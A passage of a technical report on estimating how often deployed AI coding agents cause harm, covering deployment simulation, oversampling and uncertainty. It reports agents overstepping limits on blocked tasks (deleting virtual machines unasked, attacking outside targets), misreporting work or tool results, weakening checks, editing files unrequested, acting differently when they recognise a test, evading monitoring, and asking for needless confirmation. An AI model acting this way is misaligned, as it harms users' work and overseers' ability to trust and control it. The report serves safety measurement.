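If 12 of 200 real infeasible sessions were harmful (6%), and 60 of the 200 rebuilt ones were (30%), the factor would be 6% divided by 30%, or 0.2. Sampling error alone would allow a real rate from about 3.5% to 10%, and therefore a factor from roughly 0.12 to 0.34. The factor isn't needed for the model in this comparison, since its real rate is already known. It becomes useful when the next model has laboratory results but no users yet, provided that the factor doesn't change much from one model to the next.

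### How permissions create blocked tasks

Deployment frequencies raise a separate problem, because whoever runs the agent partly determines how often it is blocked. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, gave twelve models the same 89 command-line tasks under three security policies. The open policy gave the agent full administrator rights and internet access. The strict policy, based on common company restrictions, made most of the file system read-only, removed administrator rights, and allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 internet domains. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they discovered it through ordinary error messages.

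No run under the open policy recorded a blocked action, meaning an operation that the policy refused. Under the strict policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records (33%) contained at least one. Davidovich and colleagues checked in advance which tasks the policy affected.

| Effect of the strict policy | Tasks | Runs with a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own solution still works | 50 | 14.4% |
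| Only a different, permitted solution works | 32 | 51.6% |
| No permitted solution exists | 7 | 67.8% |

Seven of the 89 tasks (7.9%) became infeasible although the requests did not change. Six required writing to a protected folder. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the list of allowed addresses, and an administrator could make it feasible again by adding the right ones. The benchmark isn't a sample of anyone's work, so 7.9% is not a deployment frequency, but it shows how much a setting can change the weights applied to laboratory harm rates.

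The results also show that counting blocked actions is a poor way to estimate how many tasks are blocked. One run in three had an action refused, about four times the share of tasks that were infeasible, because agents often hit a restriction and found another way. Counting individual refusals would be even more misleading, since runs that met the network restriction averaged 10.5 network refusals, some from installation programs that retry automatically. However, neither measure includes restrictions that an agent foresees and never tests.

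Few agents reacted to the strict policy by stopping early. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. The study didn't measure harm, but on the task with the unavailable file, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number. In the one run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent had never obtained the data and may have memorised the answer in training.

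Stricter permissions can make infeasible tasks more common while also lowering the harm rate on those tasks. In the worked example, 0.5% of sessions were infeasible and 30% of those were harmful, or 1,500 harmful sessions per million. If stricter permissions double the infeasible share to 1% but stop enough harmful actions from succeeding to cut the harm rate to 10%, the total from infeasible tasks falls to 1,000 per million. If the harm rate drops only to 20%, the total rises to 2,000. Combining the frequency from a locked-down company with the harm rate from an open laboratory container would give 3,000, which is too high in both cases.

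### Abler models, harder work and changing users

The same permissions block some models more than others. On the 82 solvable tasks, the strict policy reduced Grok 4.5's success rate by 2.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 13.5, though the models ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the difference. One task needed a statistics package whose usual download sites were blocked. Agents tried one site after another until they found that a permitted Ubuntu repository also carried it. An agent that doesn't find such a route is stuck on a task that others can complete with some extra steps.

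More capable models should therefore be able to complete some tasks that blocked their predecessors. They can repair a damaged installation that earlier models could only report, or find the answer to a vague request in the project's history. Missing signatures and passwords will still stop them, so the remaining blocks will differ from the earlier ones, and the old harm rate for the type may no longer apply.

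Users also give better models harder tasks. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 tasks are blocked for the current model, and that its successor can resolve half of them. If users then add 100 more ambitious tasks, of which 15 are blocked, the blocked share rises from 2% to 2.3% (25 of 1,100), even though the new model is better at every task. If only 5 of the new tasks were blocked, the share would fall to 1.4%. These numbers are invented, and no log study has measured how the share of blocked tasks changes from one model to the next. The falling rate of visible breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' logs doesn't isolate the effect of better models, because it combines changes in models, products and requests.

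Williams and colleagues give the same warning about their own forecasts, since recent traffic may not match how people use a more capable model. Frequencies may also change while the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour they tracked in ChatGPT, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the problem will probably be worse where agents deal with other organisations' agents, because the set of agents they may meet is unbounded and keeps changing.

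Use can be very uneven within a single institution. On the Harvard cluster, people who ran agents made up 19.5% of users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. A survey that counted every user equally would describe the typical researcher well but not the typical job.

Repeated faults add to the frequency of blocked tasks there. Within a session, agents learned quickly from errors. After a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for humans. But they started each new session without that knowledge. Of the agent users who had any failures, 57% had at least one that later recurred in the same way. Not all of these failures were blocked tasks, but a missing permission would presumably recur too. A shared note about known faults could therefore lower the frequency of blocked sessions without changing the model or what people ask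 of it.

### When weighting is defensible

A company could check the following conditions before it multiplies its own frequencies by published harm rates. Each has a remedy that keeps the calculation usable if the condition fails.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The same rule defines harm in both settings | Rescore the laboratory runs under the company's rule |
| Blocks are as easy to notice in real use | Split the task type into visible and hidden blocks, with a frequency and a harm rate for each |
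| Prohibitions are as clear and reach the agent as often | Average the rates with and without a rule, using the share of sessions where it works |
| A user is equally likely to answer | Use separate rates for attended and unattended sessions |
| The agent has the same tools, permissions and credentials within reach | Repeat the tests under the company's own configuration |
| Recognising a test doesn't change behaviour | Repeat the tests without the signs of a test, or report the limits from the awareness formula |
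| The frequencies come from the current permissions | Recount after each major change |
| The frequencies come from the current model | Label a small sample of the new model's first sessions, and use a range until then |
| The users and their requests are similar | Reweight by product and user group, using recent logs |

The combined effect of several remedies is hard to calculate from their separate effects, because they may prevent the same harm. If a clear rule and an option to ask for help would each cut a 30% harm rate to 15%, multiplying the two reductions gives 7.5%. But the true rate with both could be anywhere from 15%, if they stop exactly the same violations, to zero, if they stop entirely different ones. Measuring the rate in a single set of runs with all the product's real settings switched on avoids having to guess.

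## Estimating harm directly from real sessions

Even a company that tests its agent with every real setting switched on has to find out how often each type of task comes up. Methods that start from real sessions don't require this step, because those sessions already contain blocked tasks as often as users set them. A researcher can count the harm directly for a model already in use. OpenAI forecasts how an unreleased model will behave by having it redo parts of old conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation.

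### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method in June, and Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
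3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

Researchers don't need to identify which sampled messages lead to blocked tasks. Suppose 0.5% of messages do, and the new model does harm in 30% of those cases. A random sample of 100,000 messages will include about 500 such messages, which will produce about 150 harmful responses. These responses add 0.15 percentage points to the overall harm rate, the same as multiplying 0.5% by 30%.

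The same holds for any set of task types. Let harm(xᵢ) be 1 if the response to message i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Sorting the n sampled messages by type gives

(1/n) Σ harm(xᵢ) = Σ (nₖ/n) × ĥₖ

where nₖ is the number of messages of type k and ĥₖ is the harm rate among them. The share nₖ/n is an estimate of the deployment frequency wₖ, so the plain average on the left is already a weighted sum.

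For agents, this works only if the simulation preserves the blocks. If the real test server would reject the agent's password, the simulated server has to reject it too, because a message asking the agent to run the tests doesn't include that information. The conversation before the sampled message also reflects the old model's behavior, so a new model that would have explained the problem immediately may start from a session in which the old model has already spent an hour looking for a way around it.

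The result is a rate per response, and a session with many responses has more chances to go wrong. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly concern chat. A language model graded the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to claiming that unfinished work was complete. The team fixed its final GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release but before looking at the outcomes. It reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

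The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing tests cover nine of the categories and use "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In those nine categories, there were 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them correctly (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it predicted no change. Excluding those three changes narrows the gap considerably, to 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts.

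Predicting exact rates is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
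| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, while reusing the previous model's rate would have been too low by a factor of about three. The simulation was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release.

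On average, the simulation scored no better than the assumption that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.657), mostly because of two categories, invented facts and calculator hacking. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed little in nine categories, where assuming no change works well. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

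A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so a forecast far from the old rate is a reason to investigate. But as OpenAI points out, occasional large errors make it hard to tell a real increase from a fault in the simulation.

The category closest to misconduct on blocked tasks is claiming that unfinished work is complete. This occurred in about 0.26% of GPT-5.4's responses, and the forecast was within 9% of that rate. The old rate was even closer to it, so this category is a weak test of whether the method can anticipate a change.

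### Whether old conversations or the simulation caused the errors

A forecast can be wrong because users have changed what they ask, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations in simulation. Any gap between its rates in that simulation and its actual rates must come from the environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations with its simulated rates on GPT-5.2's conversations, to isolate the effect of using older conversations.

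The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues mainly blame a technical difference in how they generated the responses, which they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment was realistic.

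Older conversations may still matter more in other periods. Rates can also change during a single model's deployment, so the most recent conversations are probably the best to use. OpenAI gives a similar warning in the GPT-5.5 system card, where it used recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content.

### Simulating coding agents

For agents, the environment matters even more, because it determines which tasks are blocked. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage they wanted to forecast, so they used another language model to simulate the tools. This simulator had access to the original record, the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

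To check the realism, they showed a language-model judge one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of this help and in 49.5% when it had all of it. Guessing would produce about 50%.

The original record also lets the simulator repeat failures such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues think this may matter because "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment", though they don't measure how often. Laboratory runs by Chen, Zhao and colleagues only partly support this claim. Faults that needed outside help led some agents to make unsafe requests, but faults that cleared by themselves led to none.

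If a simulator lets a command succeed when the real system would keep returning an error, it removes a blocked task from the sample, and the forecast will probably be too low. A simulator can also add errors that the real system would not return, which will probably make the forecast too high. The risk is greatest when the new model does something its predecessor never tried, because the original record then has little information about how the real system would respond. A judge could miss either problem, because a successful command looks as realistic as a failed one. A more direct check would be to compare the share of simulated sessions that have a persistent error with the share of real ones.

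The first results are encouraging. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the margin of error of the real rates. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would behave worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI has since used the approach with later models, and reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that actions users had not asked for remained rare in absolute terms. In one simulation of internal work, GPT-5.6 Sol met a blocked task that no tester had planted. It could not find the virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it chose others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

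OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's laboratory test of difficult or impossible tasks, overstepping fell from 48% to zero. These results are compatible, because eliminating overstepping on such tasks would have halved the flags if it had caused half of GPT-5.6 Sol's total and nothing else had changed. The flags probably cover other misbehaviour too, so this is only one possible explanation. For internal coding work, the drop in flags is the better guide to the change in overall risk, because the simulated tasks come from that work.

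### What outsiders can learn from public data

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its conversations. To measure how much less accurate forecasts are without that access, Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

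Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. For the categories of model misconduct, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These results apply to chat, and Williams and colleagues caution that public data on agents would need its own validation.

For coding agents, outsiders can count misconduct in public logs. The research organisation Transluce checked 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff's work for agents that gave users a better picture of the work than the evidence supported, and for agents that weakened or skipped a check without permission. Severe cases of the first behaviour occurred in 1.8% of sessions, and severe cases of the second in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. The two rates can't be added to get the share of sessions with either behaviour, because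 some sessions may contain both.

One language model judged every session, and another argued against each severe verdict before Transluce accepted it. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or if the conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a test result. The figures therefore cover more than actual damage, which helps explain why they are so much higher than the rate found by Tang and colleagues, who identified eleven cases of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions. Tang and colleagues also counted only episodes in which a developer objected, while Transluce's judge could flag misconduct that no user had noticed.

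One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules. Excluding those sessions would lower the overall rate from 1.9% to roughly 1%, assuming they were a small part of the collection. Many other sessions had no review process for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9%.

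Transluce's rates include blocked tasks at their natural frequency but don't show how much of the misconduct followed a block. Some of it did, as in one session where a defective tool returned empty answers to an agent's questions and the agent recorded decisions the user had never made. If the rates hold for all 8,600 sessions, there are about 160 severe cases of each behaviour, few enough for someone to read and sort by whether they followed a block. Those counts could replace incident reports in the odds calculation. They would avoid the reporting bias in those reports because the judge reads every session, whether or not anyone complained.

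### Continuation audits start from real sessions but still need weights

The continuation audits by Lim and Neo also begin with real sessions, but a language model then steers each one towards a chosen situation. The resulting rates therefore measure how an agent behaves in that situation, not how often the situation arises. GPT-5.6 Terra got around the file protection in 94% of the audits that had no written rule. If that situation arose in one real session in 1,000, it would add about 0.09 percentage points to R.

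Their choice of sessions also favours variety over representativeness. They drew 100 sessions from a pool of 716 in which Claude Code had written all the code and nobody had recorded any misbehaviour, and took at most four from any one project. A random draw would have taken about 31 from a single project. Limiting that project's share is reasonable for studying how agents behave in different settings, but an estimate of overall harm would have to weight the project by its full share of the pool.

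Overeager behaviour doesn't require a block, so a study that looked only at blocked sessions would miss some of it. In a third scenario, the user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

Most audits were nevertheless uneventful. They were scored from 1 to 10 for how far the agent went beyond its instructions and with what consequences. About seven in ten scored 1, and the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5.

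### Oversampling blocked sessions and correcting for it

Random samples contain few cases of anything rare. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions include more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correct for the resulting bias. For agents, blocked sessions are an obvious choice to oversample. If they make up 1% of use but 50% of the sample, survey weighting would count each blocked session 0.02 times (1% divided by 50%) and each other session 1.98 times (99% divided by 50%).

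In an invented example, 1% of real sessions are blocked, and agents do harm in 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest, so the true overall rate is 0.0599%. A sample of 10,000 sessions, half of them blocked, would contain on average 250 harmful blocked sessions and 0.5 harmful unblocked ones. The uncorrected estimate would be about 2.5%, roughly 42 times too high. The correction weights each group by its share of real sessions divided by its share of the sample, which gives (250 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98) / 10,000, or 0.0599%.

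The next table shows the effect of other sample shares. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Blocked share of the sample | Harmful blocked sessions expected | Other harmful sessions expected | Standard error of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random sample) | 5 | 1 | 0.024 points |
| 18% | 90 | 0.8 | 0.012 points |
| 50% | 250 | 0.5 | 0.014 points |
| 90% | 450 | 0.1 | 0.031 points |

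Increasing blocked sessions to 18% of the sample halves the error. At 90%, so few other sessions remain that the estimate is less precise than with a random sample, even though it includes far more harmful sessions. The error is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to wₖ√(hₖ(1 − hₖ)), where wₖ is its share of use and hₖ its harm rate. A half-and-half split is reasonable if nobody knows the harm rates yet, and it also provides plenty of cases for studying how the harm happens.

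A company can estimate harm with an imperfect way of recognising blocked sessions. It could flag every session with a refused permission or several failed attempts at the same command, and sample flagged sessions at a higher rate than unflagged ones. The weights then depend on the share of flagged sessions, which software can calculate exactly. Blocked sessions that the flag misses stay in the unflagged group, where each sampled session has a large weight. A poor flag therefore makes the estimate noisier, but doesn't bias it if the company samples at random within each group.

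OpenAI's challenging prompts also overrepresent conversations that go wrong, but by an unknown amount because their sampling rates aren't known. Williams and colleagues tried to convert the results on these prompts into real rates using the pattern from three earlier models. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, this method gave an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

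Lim and Neo used this kind of correction to check their judges. For each judge, a person reviewed ten audits: four flagged, three unflagged and three borderline. Lim and Neo then weighted the results to match the full set of audits. In the scenario where users only asked questions, they estimated that the reviewer would agree with 55% of the judge's flags. That would reduce the 52 flagged audits to about 29, although ten reviews are too few for a precise figure. The reviewer and the judge disagreed about edits to comments and documents. The written rule counts these edits as violations, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts.

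### Forecasting harm that no test has produced

Even an oversampled set may contain no case of the worst outcomes. In 2025, Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such cases by estimating the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produced it in ten attempts may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The probabilities for the riskiest queries in a small test give some indication of how risky the worst queries in a larger set would be.

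Let p be a query's probability of producing the behaviour, and define its score as ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ tends to follow a straight line, aψ + b. The score that only one query in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

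In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10⁻², and for 100,000 it is 10⁻¹, or 10%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would have seen nothing worse than a one-in-10,000 chance. (These probabilities are invented.)

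In tests with requests for dangerous information, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical curve. Choosing an answer is very different from acting through tools, and they note that open-ended behaviour might differ.

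Estimating such small probabilities by repetition takes many runs, so Angell and colleagues use their deliberately unsafe model and importance weights to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They then use the estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share s of queries has a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at one in 10,000 and 10,000 new queries, this is about 63%. In their tests, estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests gave reliable predictions for the rest.

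This method would be difficult to apply to agents. It requires access to the model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. For longer conversations, they propose simulating the user and multiplying together the importance weights from each turn. Over many turns, the product would probably vary so much from run to run that a few runs would dominate the estimate.

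A developer could start more simply by rerunning each of 1,000 real blocked sessions 100 times in simulation to see whether a few cause most of the harm. If so, the developer could use the forecasts to estimate how much worse the riskiest session in a million might be.

### Choosing between direct estimation and weighting

| | Direct estimation | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Requires the text of real sessions, and often the code and tool results too | Requires only counts of task types and laboratory harm rates |
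| Rare harm | Random samples miss it, but oversampling helps | Laboratories can produce many cases, but only of the kinds they build |
| New products | Requires a trial release or sessions from a similar product | Laboratory rates are available, but the frequencies are guesses |
| Outside scrutiny | The developer can check forecasts after release, but outsiders rarely can | Anyone can question or replace a single frequency or harm rate |

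A company with good logs and an established product should usually estimate harm directly as its main method. This doesn't require agreement on what counts as infeasible, and it covers harm on tasks that nobody thought to test. The company still needs a reliable judge of harm, and judges that depend on a model's written reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so.

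Weighting is more useful than direct estimation for deciding what to change. If a company wants to know how much risk it would remove by giving agents access to a package server, it needs to know how often packages are missing and how often agents cause harm when they are. An overall harm rate doesn't provide this. An outside auditor may find it easier to get a table of frequencies than private conversations, but then has to trust the company's classification or check a sample of it.

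A new product has no sessions to replay. Sessions from an older product can help if people will use both in similar ways, but they contain few of the blocks that a new tool or permission will create. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works after such a jump in a model's capabilities. Until a small trial release supplies real sessions, a company can calculate R for a range of plausible frequencies, using harm rates measured with the new tools.

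## Uncertainty, severity and scale in the final risk estimate

Testing a range of frequencies shows the effect of one unknown at a time. The four-type example has four unknown harm rates and three unknown shares, with ordinary tasks taking the remaining share, and all seven estimates can be wrong at once. Even a precise R would not show how bad the harmful sessions are or how many a company should expect in a year.

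### How errors in frequencies and harm rates combine

If the errors are small and independent, the standard error of R follows from

σ(R)² ≈ Σ [(hₖ − h₁)² σ(wₖ)² + wₖ² σ(hₖ)²]

where σ is the standard error of each quantity and h₁ is the harm rate on ordinary tasks. The formula subtracts h₁ because an error in a blocked type's share usually comes with an opposite error in the ordinary share.

Suppose a company labels 10,000 independent sessions and finds 50 infeasible ones, while its laboratory records harm in 30 of 100 infeasible runs. The standard errors are 0.07 percentage points for the share and 4.6 points for the harm rate. They contribute errors of 0.021 and 0.023 points to R, which combine to 0.031 points, less than their sum, because independent errors often partly cancel. With 1,000 laboratory runs instead of 100, the total would still be 0.022 points because the error in the share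 would not change.

Most estimates will be far rougher than this, and then it is easier to think in factors. If the infeasible share could be wrong by a factor of 5 and the harm rate by a factor of 2, their product could be wrong by a factor of 10, but only if both were at the same extreme. The combined factor is

exp(√((ln 5)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 5.8

so the 1,500 harmful infeasible sessions per million in the example become a range from about 260 to 8,650.

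The next table gives every input in the example a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Like the original figures, these ranges are invented. The last two columns show R when one input moves to either end of its range and the other harm rates and blocked shares stay fixed.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | R at the low end | R at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible share | 0.5% | 0.1–2.5% | 0.16% | 0.88% |
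| Harm rate, ordinary | 0.05% | 0.01–0.25% | 0.24% | 0.45% |
| Harm rate, infeasible | 30% | 15–60% | 0.20% | 0.43% |
| Harm rate, broken | 2% | 0.5–8% | 0.24% | 0.43% |
| Harm rate, underspecified | 0.3% | 0.1–0.9% | 0.25% | 0.35% |
| Underspecified share | 12% | 4–36% | 0.26% | 0.34% |
| Broken share | 2.5% | 1.25–5% | 0.25% | 0.33% |

A simulation varies all the inputs at once. It draws a random value for each one, gives ordinary tasks the remaining share, calculates R, and repeats this many thousands of times. With lognormal distributions, which make a value twice the central one as likely as a value half of it, 90% of the results fall between about 0.14% and 1.1%. The median is 0.36% and the mean is 0.46%. Both are above the original 0.2785% because the inputs can rise further than they can fall.

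Uncertainty about the infeasible share causes most of the spread. If the company knew that share exactly, the 90% range would shrink to about 0.18–0.65%. Knowing the infeasible harm rate exactly would only lower the top of the range from 1.1% to 1.0%. With these inputs, the company should spend its next month labelling sessions rather than running more impossible tasks. A company with good logs but few tests could reach the opposite conclusion.

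The simulation also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for harm rates that all come from one laboratory. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, using a task that tempts agents to cheat. When an added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A thousand runs of the original task would measure the 34% rate to within about 3 percentage points, but they wouldn't show that one added sentence could change it almost fivefold. A simulation could allow for such shared errors by multiplying all four harm rates by a single uncertain factor, so that they rise and fall together.

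### What a count of zero rules out

When no run is harmful, the usual standard error is also zero, which is plainly too optimistic. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

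OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means the action seemed to be part of a broader misaligned plan. GPT-6 Astra received no level 4 flags. The upper bound on the level 4 rate is 3/54,218, or about 55 per million tasks. That is a low rate, but a company running ten million such tasks could not rule out several hundred level 4 cases on this evidence alone.

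Finding no harm in a given number of test runs limits the final risk estimate more tightly for rare task types than for common ones. If 2,000 runs of infeasible tasks produce no harm, the upper bound on their harm rate is 0.15%. Infeasible tasks make up 0.5% of sessions, so they could add at most about 8 harmful sessions per million. Ordinary tasks make up 85% of sessions, so with the same result they could still add up to 1,275 per million.

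The bound also accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between tests. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible hacking tasks. But the same system card reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Astra went after targets outside simulated hacking challenges in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Earlier attempts at these challenges had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior.

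### Why sessions from one user count for less

The 3/n rule and the standard errors above assume that sessions are independent, but sessions from one user are not, because they share instructions, projects and tools.

One user supplied almost half of Transluce's severe cases of weakened checks. Without that user, the rate of 1.9% would fall by roughly 0.9 points, three times the margin of error of about 0.3 points that 8,600 independent sessions would give. The published rate would have been quite different if the collection had happened to miss this person or to include two more like them.

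Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with a design effect. If each user contributes m sessions, and ρ is the correlation between sessions of the same user, then n sessions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 10,000 sessions from 200 users, 50 each, with a correlation of 0.1. They are worth about 1,700 independent sessions. If none was harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.18%, six times the 0.03% that 3/n would give for the full 10,000.

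The logs that Tang and colleagues studied give a rough value for ρ. A session was 18 percentage points more likely to contain a breakdown if the previous session in its repository contained one, so the correlation between neighbouring sessions is approximately 0.18. The logs average about 12.6 sessions per repository. If all pairs of sessions in a repository were this strongly correlated, the 20,574 sessions would provide as much information as about 6,600 independent ones. Distant sessions are probably less alike, which would raise that number, but some repositories contribute far more sessions than average, which would lower it. Severe harm may also cluster more than ordinary breakdowns do.

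Resampling whole users is simpler in practice. A researcher draws users at random with replacement, keeps all the sessions of each user drawn, recalculates the rate, and repeats this a thousand times. Transluce's most prolific user would be missing from about 37% of these repetitions and would appear two or three times in others, so the spread of results would show how much the rate depends on that user.

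Laboratory runs cluster by task in the same way, so for estimating the cheating rate across puzzles, three thousand runs of one puzzle are closer to one observation than to three thousand. In Vaid's networks of agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on one puzzle, which would suggest an upper bound of 0.1% on the cheating rate, but up to 30% cheated on another.

### Adding severity

R counts a needless edit and a lost database equally, provided that the rule for harm covers both. Expected harm corrects this by including severity:

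E = Σ wₖhₖsₖ

where sₖ is the average severity of a harmful session of type k, in some common unit such as money or hours of repair work.

The best public data on severity come from Tang and colleagues, who graded the damage in their 16,118 episodes. In 90.50%, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.44% (1,361 episodes), the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, typically to the code at hand, such as a broken build. Damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes (0.07%). One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work, and another finalised a release without confirmation. Five of the 11 episodes affected systems outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases.

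The study counted only 11 serious cases, so chance alone would allow a true figure from about 5 to 20. The severity labels were also its least reliable, and the language model matched the experts' label only 64% of the time. If 1% of the 1,361 cases labelled easily reversed were actually hard to reverse, the number of serious cases would more than double.

These figures also come from agents that people were watching. In 91.49% of the episodes with a logged ending, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues warn that this oversight will weaken as people delegate longer tasks. An agent working overnight could have the same harm rate but a much higher average severity.

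The next table adds invented severities to the worked example, on the assumption that harm on infeasible tasks is mostly cheating on tests, while harm on broken tasks more often involves misused credentials or changed permissions.

| Task type | Harmful sessions per million | Average hours lost | Hours lost per million sessions | Share of harmful sessions | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
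| Ordinary | 425 | 8 | 3,400 | 15% | 31% |
| Underspecified | 360 | 3 | 1,080 | 13% | 10% |
| Broken | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 18% | 46% |
| Infeasible | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 54% | 14% |
| All sessions | 2,785 | 3.9 | 10,980 | 100% | 100% |

Infeasible tasks still cause more than half of the harmful sessions but only about a seventh of the expected harm. Doubling the harm rate on broken tasks would now add more than three times as many lost hours as doubling it on infeasible ones.

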